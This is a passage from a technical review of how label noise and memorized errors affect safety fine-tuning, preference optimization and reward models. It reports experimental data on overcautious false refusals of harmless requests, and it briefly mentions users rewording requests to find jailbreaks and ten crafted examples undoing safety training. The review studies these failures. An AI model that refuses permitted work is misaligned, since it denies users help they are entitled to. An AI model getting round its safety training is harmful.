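Benign overfitting requires many more weak directions than training examples, and the classification theorems require roughly the square of the number of examples. Close to its starting weights, a network behaves approximately like a linear model with one feature per parameter, so a language model with 8 billion parameters has at most about 8 billion directions. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, and the square of that is about 26 billion, so the model has too few directions even if every parameter counts as a separate one. With a few hundred pairs, it would easily have enough.

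The parameter count is also only an upper limit, because the directions have to be similar in strength, and pretraining makes some features far stronger than others. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, measured the final-layer representations that Llama-3.1-8B gives to statements expressing various attitudes. The average cosine similarity between a statement and the mean of its group was 0.956, so two statements from the same group would typically have a similarity of about 0.91. The theorems assume a value near zero. Much of the similarity may come from a component common to all inputs, which would act like an intercept and do little harm. The measurement doesn't show how many directions the rest, about 9% of the squared length, covers.

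Many developers also save memory by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a low-rank update to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an update of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. With four such matrices in each of 32 layers, the updates total about 17 million parameters, or roughly 100 for each HH-RLHF pair. That could be enough to memorize the wrong labels, but under the squared rule, overfitting would be benign only for data sets of up to about 4,000 examples. For larger ones, the setting looks more like that of Wen and colleagues, where parameters outnumber examples by a fixed factor and an exact fit leaves a lasting error. So if the model fits all the labels, low-rank training on a large data set shifts the predicted overfitting from benign towards tempered.

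### A few passes from a pretrained start

Safety fine-tuning may not meet the theorems' assumptions. The theorems describe a model at the end of training, once it has reached the minimum-norm or maximum-margin solution. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, point out that developers usually fine-tune for a limited number of steps and stop while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their 2025 experiments on language models, they trained for two passes over the data in batches of 100. With about 900 training statements for each attitude, that is about 18 updates.

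A model whose training stops this early may have learned few of the wrong labels, in which case the harm comes from the noise itself and not from fitting the labels exactly. Some training runs are much longer. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used 16 passes over the data for supervised fine-tuning. Even a long run may not end at the solution the theorems describe, because the proofs are for plain gradient descent and most developers use optimizers that rescale the step for each parameter.

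Starting from a pretrained model matters less than it might seem. In linear regression, gradient descent from starting coefficients $\theta_0$ reaches the solution that fits every label with the smallest change from $\theta_0$:

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(y - X\theta_0).$$

If we substitute $y = X\theta^* + \varepsilon$, the error in the coefficients is

$$\hat\theta - \theta^* = -(I-P)(\theta^*-\theta_0) + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon,$$

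where $P$ projects onto the directions that the training inputs cover. The first term is the signal that the model has failed to learn, and it is smaller if $\theta_0$ is already close to the ideal coefficients. The second term is the stored noise, and $\theta_0$ doesn't appear in it. A good starting point therefore reduces how much the model has to learn from the labels, but not the harm from fitting the wrong ones. DPO resembles this case, since every margin starts at zero.

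Pretraining also affects the features in $X$. If the distinction between harmful and harmless requests is already a strong feature, a few updates can teach the model the right rule before it fits many random errors. Such strong features also make it easier for the model to learn a labeling mistake that covers a whole topic.

### Requests that users choose

Benign overfitting results concern average error on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases, but real requests can differ from the training set in many ways. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies this mismatch for linear models whose training data meet the conditions for benign overfitting but whose test inputs follow a different distribution.

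In the earlier example with 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the noise stored in the weak directions adds an error of only $0.01\sigma^2$ on ordinary inputs. This error rises to $0.1\sigma^2$ if new inputs have ten times as much variance in the weak directions, and to $\sigma^2$ if they have a hundred times as much. A model that uses only the strong directions is unaffected by this shift.

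Some users also search for failures. If a model fails on 1% of the ways to word a harmful request, and the failures are independent, someone who tries 100 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The theorems on adversarial risk concern small changes to an input, but a person looking for failures can rewrite the whole request. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way, because it raises the probability of responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. For both reasons, average error on held-out data is likely to understate the harm.

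### What a preference loss does with a 70–30 split

The theorems are mostly about whether a model gives the right answer. Preference training also produces a margin, which represents the model's confidence, and fitting the labels exactly can affect accuracy and the margin very differently.

Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses to a borderline request, and 70 prefer the first. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the first response, the average loss per label is

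$$L(m) = -0.7\log\sigma(m) - 0.3\log\sigma(-m).$$

The loss has derivative $\sigma(m) - 0.7$ at margin $m$, so it is lowest when the model gives the first response a probability of exactly 70%. That happens at $m = \ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$, where the loss is 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 1.51 at a margin of 5. No model of any size can fit all 100 labels, because a positive margin contradicts 30 of them and a negative margin contradicts the other 70.

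*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, the best margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is infinite when everyone agrees.

If each of the 100 people instead judges a different pair of the same borderline kind, each pair has only one label, so no pair has conflicting labels. A flexible model can give 70 pairs a positive margin and 30 a negative one, then keep reducing the loss by enlarging the margins. The loss on a pair falls from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 in the labelled direction to 0.000045 at 10, and no finite margin minimises it. As training continues, the model's probabilities on these pairs approach 0% or 100% and no longer reflect the 70–30 split.

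Most developers are in this second position. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the vast majority of preference data sets either use a single rater or are published with only the combined label.

In DPO, a growing margin directly changes what the language model writes. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a margin of 0.85 means training has changed the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of about 4,800, and a margin of 5 means a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$. The constant $\beta$ is meant to keep the model near its starting point, but it can't if the best margin is infinite. IPO's designers, who proposed it as an alternative to DPO, made this objection. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarizes it, DPO overfits when preferences are close to unanimous and in effect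 ignores the penalty for drifting.

Labels can also conflict without anyone judging the same pair twice. If A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, no set of scores fits all three labels, because the three score margins add up to zero and so can't all be positive. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model can't remove this limit. If all three pairs among three responses are labeled and a fifth of the labels flip at random, 16% of the triples become cycles like this one. Data sets that compare several responses to each prompt are therefore harder to fit exactly than those with one pair per prompt.

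### Why the ranking can survive when the confidence doesn't

Whether a model picks the majority's answer depends only on the sign of its margin. In the 70–30 case, a model with a margin of 0.85 and a model with a margin of 50 both agree with 70% of people, which is the best any model can do. But a margin of 0.85 corresponds to a probability of about 70%, which matches the real share, while a margin of 50 corresponds to almost 100%, even though 30% of people disagree. A model whose probabilities match the real shares is called calibrated.

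A small calculation shows how calibration can fail on new pairs. Suppose each of the 100 pairs has one feature that they all share and an equally strong feature of its own, and a linear model is trained on them by gradient descent from zero. A new pair of the same kind also has the shared feature, but the weight on its own feature is still zero, so only the shared feature affects the model's output.

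| Stage of training | Lowest margin on any training label | Probability that the model gives the majority's answer on a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% |
| Shared feature learned | −0.7 | 70% |
| All labels just fitted | 0 | 71% |
| Training continues | 1.1 | 76% |
| | 2.9 | 85% |
| | 7.9 | 98% |

The model ranks new pairs correctly at every stage after the start. When it first fits all the wrong labels, its confidence on new pairs is still almost right. That confidence becomes less accurate afterwards, as the loss keeps increasing margins that already have the labelled sign. A developer who wants usable probabilities therefore has to track the size of the margins as well as the number of labels fitted.

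IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO has a fixed target margin of ½ for every pair, so the margins can't grow without limit. If 100 people split 70–30 on one pair, the squared loss is lowest at a margin of 0.2. In the example with 100 different pairs, the smallest exact fit gives a new pair a margin of 0.198, which reflects the 70–30 split almost perfectly, even though each training pair has a margin of ½ in one direction or the other. So the miscalibration in this example comes from combining an exact fit with the logistic loss.

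Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a general version of the problem in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is random with a probability that depends on the input, much as if it came from one person picked from a divided population. They prove that with at least as many dimensions as examples, gradient descent eventually fits every label, and its coefficients then grow without limit. In that limit, the calibration error (the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true one) stays above a positive constant, and the expected logistic loss on new cases becomes infinite. If training stops at the right time, both the calibration error and the excess loss go to zero as the amount of data grows. The right time depends on the true coefficients, which a developer doesn't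 know, so the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

Fitting all the labels doesn't always preserve the ranking either. For one class of problems, in which few features matter and the dimension is of order $n\log n$, Wu and colleagues show that every model that fits all the labels has an excess classification error of at least about $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. To halve that bound, a developer with 1,000 examples would need a trillion. A model that stops early needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. In the small calculation above, the ranking is preserved because each pair's own feature has no effect on other pairs, the same condition that makes overfitting benign.

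Real reward models give confident scores to pairs that people disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two data sets in which several people had judged each pair. One model learned from combined helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale. On held-out pairs, the average difference between its two scores was 1.57 when people agreed, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

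Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. On one data set, the average probability that a Bradley–Terry model assigned to its preferred response fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where people agreed, but the model still didn't clearly separate those pairs from contested ones. One likely reason is that a model can't predict from the text of a new pair whether people will disagree about it, so its confidence falls on all pairs. The study doesn't report whether the models had fitted their training labels, so we can't tell how much of the overconfidence comes from interpolation.

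Information about disagreement can survive when labels are spread over many examples. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language models to predict how people's preferences would divide. With 50,000 labels in each case, models trained on one label per prompt did better than models trained on ten per prompt. The one-label models used reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate probabilities, and the ten-label models used supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the labels. But it shows that a model can use single labels to estimate how people divide, by pooling similar cases. A model that memorizes each label separately benefits much less from pooling.

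Developers can also correct some of the overconfidence after training. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied models that rate the severity of cyberbullying, trained on the majority label for each comment. The Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, was 0.294 before correction. Rescaling the outputs using only the majority labels reduced it to 0.182, and a correction fitted to the full range of annotators' labels reduced it to 0.144. Much of the information about disagreement was therefore still in the models' outputs, hidden by overconfidence.

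Even a calibrated margin can't show why people disagree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A margin of 0.85 could mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that people have strong and opposing views about whether one of them is dangerous. A safety team would probably want to treat those cases differently.

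### Guarantees after a limited number of steps

Im and Li's theory comes closest to actual preference training, because it allows wrong labels and doesn't require the loss to approach zero. It covers DPO, IPO and several related losses under two kinds of label noise. In the first, each label flips independently with probability $\eta$. In the second, labellers are uncertain, and are more likely to choose the wrong response when the two are closer in quality. A parameter $\omega$ sets how uncertain they are, and a large value makes every label nearly random. The results for the second kind are nearly the same as for the first if we convert $\omega$ into an equivalent flip rate.

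The theory describes prompts with two possible one-word answers, such as "yes" and "no". The prompts fall into two groups according to which answer is better. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each group clusters around its own mean direction. The angle $2\phi$ between the mean directions and the concentration $\gamma$ of the clusters determine how separable the groups are. A larger $\gamma$ means tighter clusters.

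If the clusters are far enough apart and training stops early enough, the model's clean test error is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{as long as}\quad \eta \le \frac12 - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right).$$

The flip rate appears only in the condition, so below the threshold the error bound doesn't get worse as more labels flip. With enough data, the threshold approaches 50%. The amount of data needed grows with the flip rate, at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\eta)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithms. Compared with clean labels, this factor is about 2.8 times as large at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. When the flip rate is close to 50%, the expected error rises almost linearly towards that of a coin toss.

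The proof tracks the model's decision boundary during training. The first update points along the difference between the average representations of the two labelled groups. On average, random label flips multiply this difference by $1-2\eta$ and leave its direction unchanged. Because training time is limited, the boundary stays close to where the first update put it.

The formal conditions are far from realistic. The detailed version of the theorem requires $\cos\phi$ to be below 0.2, so the two mean directions must be more than 157 degrees apart. It also requires $\tan\phi \le \sqrt{\log n}$, and together these conditions require more than $e^{24}$ examples, or about 26 billion. Im and Li's measurements of Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the angle between the groups is only about 2 degrees for one attitude they tested and 8 degrees for another. These small angles probably exaggerate the difficulty,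 because the large component that all prompts share pushes the two groups' updates in opposite directions and mostly cancels. Even so, the theorem doesn't give a usable number for any real data set.

The experiments support the general pattern. Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, and separately on statements about a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate. The model's representations of the two sides were 3.6 times as far apart for acausal trades as for safety precautions. Accuracy on acausal trades held up until a fairly high share of the labels were flipped, while accuracy on safety precautions soon began to fall in a nearly straight line. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two sides more clearly and was more robust to flipped labels, and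 a smaller model did worse on both. Random errors may therefore do less damage in a model that already represents the relevant distinction well.

These results concern the harm from label noise, and provide almost no evidence about whether fitting that noise adds to it. When the boundary stays close to the correct one, nearly all the mislabelled training examples fall on the correct side of it, so the model hasn't fitted their wrong labels. Im and Li's 2024 theory does guarantee a positive margin on every training example after a limited number of steps, but it assumes that all the labels are correct.

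Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when some examples are more likely than others to be mislabeled. That seems too optimistic for safety data. Their proof assumes that flips are unrelated to where an example lies within its cluster, so that the errors point in all directions and cancel. If the errors fall on one topic, they point the same way and add up. In the medication example, the average flip rate is only 6%, well below the theorem's threshold for a large data set, yet a model that learns the topic gives the wrong answer to every request about medication.

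## Experiments with wrong labels in supervised fine-tuning

Few experiments with supervised training test a model both before and after it memorizes wrong labels, so few can measure how much fitting those labels exactly harms the model. The clearest of these found almost no harm, but it used small models, simple tasks and few wrong labels. Experiments that put more wrong labels into the training data of pretrained models found large drops in accuracy, but didn't check whether the models had fitted those labels.

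### Memorized errors in arithmetic

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer from scratch to add pairs of four-digit numbers. They gave it 40,000 sums and replaced 5% of the answers with random numbers that were wrong in every digit. These errors had no pattern, so the model could fit them only by memorizing each one. Training lasted about 600 passes through the data.

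The model learned to add before it memorized the wrong labels. After about 200 passes through the training data, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after about 250 passes. By the end it reproduced nearly all 2,000 of them, but its accuracy on new sums was still close to 100%, so fitting the wrong labels added almost nothing to its error on clean test data.

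Most of these measurements cover only the first digit of each answer. Du and colleagues focused on it because it largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct first digit of a memorized sum, the model completed the correct answer almost every time.

Their other task used questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question, the model has to recall who Adam's mentor is and then whom that person has a crush on. The researchers replaced 5% of the answers in 6,400 training questions with random names. An eight-layer model again learned the general method first and memorized the errors later, though it never answered all the mislabelled questions correctly in between. It also finished with nearly perfect accuracy on new questions.

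### What the model computes when it gives a memorized answer

Du and colleagues found that a model still does the arithmetic when it recognizes a mislabelled sum, rather than skipping it and taking the wrong answer from a separate lookup table. They applied the model's final output step to its earlier layers to see what it would have answered at each point. On memorized sums, the next-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

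The model had done at least part of the addition by then, but the 50% result doesn't prove that it had finished, since adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry gives the right first digit about half the time. In the question task, a simple classifier recovered the correct name from a middle layer more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the memorized wrong answers became less likely. Recalling a memorized name doesn't require the mentor's identity, so the model must have built its memory of the errors partly on its reasoning. The erasure harmed correct answers on new questions more.

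A single neuron shows how the model stores an exception. The training data labeled 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error responds strongly to sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. It did so before and after the model memorized the errors, but its response to this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the earlier neuron activations in the upper layers, the model lost most of its memorized errors and still handled new sums well.

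This resembles the narrow spike in the theory of harmless interpolation, and the task makes such a fit easy. There are 16 million possible sums and only 2,000 wrong labels, so a new sum is rarely close to a mislabelled one. The model could also make errors on the few sums that are close and still have a near-perfect average.

Spare capacity also mattered. A four-layer model was too small for the question task even with few wrong labels, and its accuracy fell further as the researchers added more of them. With 10% of the labels wrong, it answered 68% of new questions correctly. Larger models gave similar results at all the noise rates tested, but Du and colleagues went no higher than 10%, and they expect accuracy to collapse eventually as the rate rises.

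They repeated the addition experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and saw the same change between its early and late layers, but they first reset its weights to random values, so none of their results come from a pretrained model. The label errors were also random, and each question had one correct answer, whereas safety labels often have non-random errors and no single correct answer.

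### Flipping 20% to 40% of the labels in pretrained models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers pretrained models and much higher noise rates. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They used 10,000 training reviews, flipped some of the labels, and measured accuracy on 1,000 correctly labelled reviews:

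| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

The researchers don't report accuracy on the flipped training reviews, so we don't know how many wrong labels the models fitted. Each model made only three passes over the reviews, which may be too few to memorize thousands of random flips, though pretrained models can learn quickly.

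The test results don't settle whether Qwen2 memorized the wrong labels either. If it had copied the label of the most similar training review, it would have been wrong about 20%, 30% and 40% of the time at the three noise rates. It was wrong 9%, 18% and 42% of the time. At the two lower rates, it either left many wrong labels unfitted or fitted them with limited damage to its test accuracy. At 40%, its error is close to what copying would produce, but a model that had memorized nothing could do just as badly if three passes over the training data were too few to learn the task from such noisy labels.

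Results at the 40% rate also vary greatly between runs. In three further runs with different random seeds, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the last model had either learned the labels backwards or often written something that wasn't a valid label. The second explanation is plausible, because the test counts any answer that doesn't match the label as wrong, and Llama-2 scored only 1.1% before fine-tuning. Such a collapse is weak evidence about memorization. The 57.7% for Qwen2 comes from a single run and could also be unrepresentative.

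Which labels the researchers flipped also mattered. With 40% flipped, GPT-2 scored 82.3% when they chose the reviews at random and 75.5% when they chose those with the most influence on the model. The table shows the 75.5% figure, so it overstates the harm from random flips, at least for GPT-2. The researchers also cite earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, performed well despite random flips but much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text. This fits the expectation that errors concentrated on one topic do more harm than scattered ones.

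Noisy labels changed the models' later layers most. The researchers compared the internal representations of models trained on clean and noisy labels, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Two models trained on clean labels with different random seeds scored at least 0.89, while a model trained on clean labels and one trained on noisy labels scored between 0.11 and 0.42. The representations differed even for reviews on which both models made the same prediction. In Qwen2's final layer, with 40% of labels flipped, the score was 0.61 for those reviews and 0.26 for reviews whose prediction changed. These changes are much larger than the exceptions in the addition model, but they reflect everything the models learned from the noisy data, not just what they memorized.

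There is some evidence that pretrained models also learn general patterns before errors. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, earlier researchers used noisy labels to train BERT to find names in text. They observed fast learning, then a stable phase, then memorization of the errors. The Yelp experiments don't compare a model before and after it memorizes the errors.

### When accuracy holds but other qualities get worse

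The addition experiment measured harm by accuracy, which can miss other effects of a close fit. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems and compared the model after three and ten passes through the data. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, hardly changed. But its perplexity on the test's reference solutions, which is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability, was 4.5 times as high after ten passes. The researchers call this combination of stable accuracy and higher perplexity over-memorization.

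| | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy with a neutral opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less familiar benchmarks | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |

Calibration error here means the average gap between confidence and accuracy. After ten passes, most of the model's answers had confidence above 90%, although it got almost a quarter of the GSM8K problems wrong. Accuracy changed much less than calibration. It fell by about two points on unfamiliar benchmarks, but nearly half of that drop came from a single benchmark, and accuracy rose on another. All these figures come from one pair of checkpoints, so small differences could be partly chance.

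The training loss explains why a model's confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. Each step raises the probability of the next word in the reference solution and lowers that of every other word. Most maths problems have several valid solutions, but the model is trained on only one and gradually assigns the others very low probabilities. It can still reach the right answer using the one solution it favours. Preference training has the same problem when the margins between preferred and rejected responses keep growing after the model already ranks every pair as labelled.

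Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, in code generation and science questions, and with both full fine-tuning and low-rank updates. Higher learning rates and more passes over the data made it appear sooner. They did not add wrong labels, so the harms in the table come from fitting ordinary training data too closely. Their results still limit what we can conclude from the addition experiment, because a model with perfect first-digit accuracy could be badly overconfident or sensitive to small changes in the question, and Du and colleagues didn't test for either.

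High perplexity alone does not prove harm. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on only 2,000 samples for 260 passes, until its training loss was almost zero. Perplexity on other text rose sharply, but when the model always chose the most likely next word, the share of repeated two-word sequences in its writing fell from 59% to 14%. Ruan and colleagues found that over-memorized models give less varied answers when they attempt the same problem many times. The two findings are compatible, since a model can repeat itself less within each text and still write much the same text every time.

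### Why correct refusals can cause false ones

Refusal training produces many false refusals even when the labels are correct. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training continued, the models refused a larger share of harmful requests, but also a larger share of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. By the end, they refused more than 20% of these harmless ones.

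The researchers explain this with an approximation for how one training step affects the model's answer to a different prompt. If the model trains on prompt $x$ with target $y$, the log-probabilities of its first word on another prompt $x'$ change by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\alpha\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's word scores on $x$. When a parameter change alters the scores on $x$, the matrix $K$ measures how much the same change alters the scores on $x'$. The matrix $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The first word matters most because a response that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

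When $K$ between two prompts is large, a refusal learned on one spreads to the other. Lu and colleagues measured $K$ for 25 harmful prompts, 25 that only sounded harmful and 25 ordinary ones. $K$ between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was already high before safety training, which hardly changed it.

They tested the explanation by first training the models to represent the two groups differently, then running the same safety training as before. The share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered in the OR-Bench benchmark rose from 34% to 71%, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts stayed about the same, at 95% and 94%. None of the OR-Bench prompts were in the separation training. The other two models also improved, so the similarity between prompts is probably a cause of false refusals.

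The same formula suggests that a mistaken refusal of the Python question would make the model more likely to refuse similar technical questions, adding to the effect of correct refusals of harmful requests that mention killing. Correctly labelled harmless questions would counteract this, but the benefit seems unreliable. When Lu and colleagues added harmful-sounding prompts to the safety training data, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, but stayed at 59% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 72% to 69% for a smaller Qwen model.

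### How the wording of refusals affects false refusals

Changing only the text of the refusals can greatly reduce false refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided typical refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason why the request is harmful. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied the response to the harmful requests. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The XSTest column covers only the safe prompts in that benchmark. OKTest contains similar safe prompts, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful prompts.

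| Response in training | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%, but made the model slightly less safe on one of the two benchmarks of harmful prompts. Both percentages are lower than they would be if only full refusals counted as failures, because partial refusals and overcautious answers to the harmless prompts also count.

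"Thank you for asking!" caused nearly as many false refusals as the stock refusal did, even though it doesn't refuse anything. Much of the problem therefore comes from starting every response to a harmful request in the same way. The model can learn to produce that opening whenever a prompt contains the vocabulary of a harmful request, regardless of what the user wants. Varying the refusal sentence helped, and so did moving it to the end of the response. Reasons that named the specific request worked better than generic ones and raised the share of XSTest prompts answered to 80%.

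Kim and Kim also tested directly whether models link refusal to particular words. They trained five versions of the model on the same harmful requests, and in each version added the stock refusal only for requests containing one word ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). Each version answered harmless questions containing its word less often. The "shoot" version, for example, answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone.

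The evidence is weaker for some of the other words. The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% in the "money" version, but it also fell to 42% in all four other versions, so only six points of the drop, or three of the 50 test questions, are specific to the word. However, the direction was the same for all five words, and another test supports the conclusion. The researchers examined which words in 79 harmless prompts most affected the model's choice of its first word. These were mainly risky-sounding words in 61% of the prompts after training with stock refusals, and in none after training on reasons alone.

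A fixed refusal is also very easy to learn. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a response written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also produced them for harmful requests it hadn't seen. It never reproduced the request-specific responses as exactly, because their content depended on the request.

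With a fixed refusal, the model only has to decide whether to give the standard response to each prompt. That brings refusal training close to the two-way classification in the theorems, and probably makes a wrong refusal easy to fit, because the model only has to reverse its decision for a single prompt. To fit a wrong refusal with a specific reason, it would have to learn an explanation of a harm that the request doesn't involve. No experiment here compares the two kinds of refusal.

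A model can also quickly lose what it learns quickly in this way. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. When the training responses to harmful instructions were fixed refusals, the share of harmful responses on AdvBench rose from 42% after the safety training to 80% at the end. When they explained why each request was harmful, the share rose from 35% to 61%.

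On XSTest, however, those explanatory responses led to about the same rate of false refusals as fixed refusals did, which seems to conflict with Kim and Kim's results. One possible reason is that Kim and Kim edited out every refusal phrase, while Zhang and colleagues' responses could still contain them. Kim and Kim also used a larger share of harmful requests (20% compared with 10%), so their models may have had more false refusals to remove.

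### The untested case: inconsistent refusal labels

None of these refusal experiments varied the share of inconsistent labels, such as refusals attached to harmless requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came closest by varying how much of the training data was about safety. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the total, and to 97% when it made up all of it. But a model with no safety training shouldn't refuse 63% of harmless prompts, which casts doubt on the measurements. Even if they are right, they show the effect of training on more refusals rather than on wrong ones.

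The evidence is better for errors in the other direction, where the training data show the model answering harmful requests. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which as few as ten such examples compromised a model's safety training. The researchers chose those examples to do damage, so ten random labelling mistakes would probably do less. Still, the result suggests that mistaken answers and mistaken refusals could have very different consequences, which a single flip rate for both would hide.

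A direct test would need harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, with correct labels for both. Researchers could reverse a growing share of the labels, in one direction at a time, either at random or within a single topic. After each pass through the training data, they would record how many reversed labels the model had fitted, how many new harmless requests it refused and how many new harmful ones it answered. If refusals behave like the sums, random errors should do little extra harm as the model memorizes them. Errors within one topic should do most of their harm before the model memorizes them, as in the medication example.

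## Experiments with flipped preferences and wrong rewards

Researchers have run part of the missing experiment on preference pairs by reversing a known share of the labels, training a model on the result and testing it against correct labels. More flips almost always produce a worse model, but these studies rarely measure how many of the flipped labels the model fitted.

Reinforcement learning differs because the model trains on its own answers. A wrong reward can make a bad answer more common, which gives the model more chances to be rewarded for it.

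### A test with exactly known noise

In the first systematic test, Gao and colleagues used a model's labels instead of human ones, so that they would know which labels were wrong. For each of two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model on human preferences and treated its rankings as correct. A smaller model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold model's rankings, reversed some of the labels, and trained the smaller model on them with DPO.

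The gold model also determined the win rate, where 50% means no improvement over the model before DPO. The test therefore measures clean performance directly, but only by the gold model's standard.

Gao and colleagues simulated three kinds of noise:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise mostly affects close calls. If the gold scores of two responses differ by $g$, the labeller picks the better one with probability $\sigma(g/\gamma)$, and a larger $\gamma$ means more mistakes.
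- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's gold score before ranking the pair, much as an imperfect reward model would.

They adjusted each kind of noise to produce rates from 5% to 50%. On the summaries, stochastic noise reached 20% with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 40% with $\gamma = 3.9$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the labeller mislabels about 25% of pairs with a score gap of 1 and about 1% of pairs with a gap of 4. At $\gamma = 3.9$, it mislabels 44% and 26% of these pairs, respectively, so stochastic noise becomes more like random flipping as the rate rises.

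At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that harm depends on the rate of noise rather than its type. But in all three simulations, every pair's label is more likely to favour the better response as long as the noise rate is below 50%. None of them includes a topic on which most labels are wrong, or a labeller who always prefers refusals, so the conclusion doesn't cover the content-dependent errors that auditors find in safety data.

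### Why the last few points cost the most

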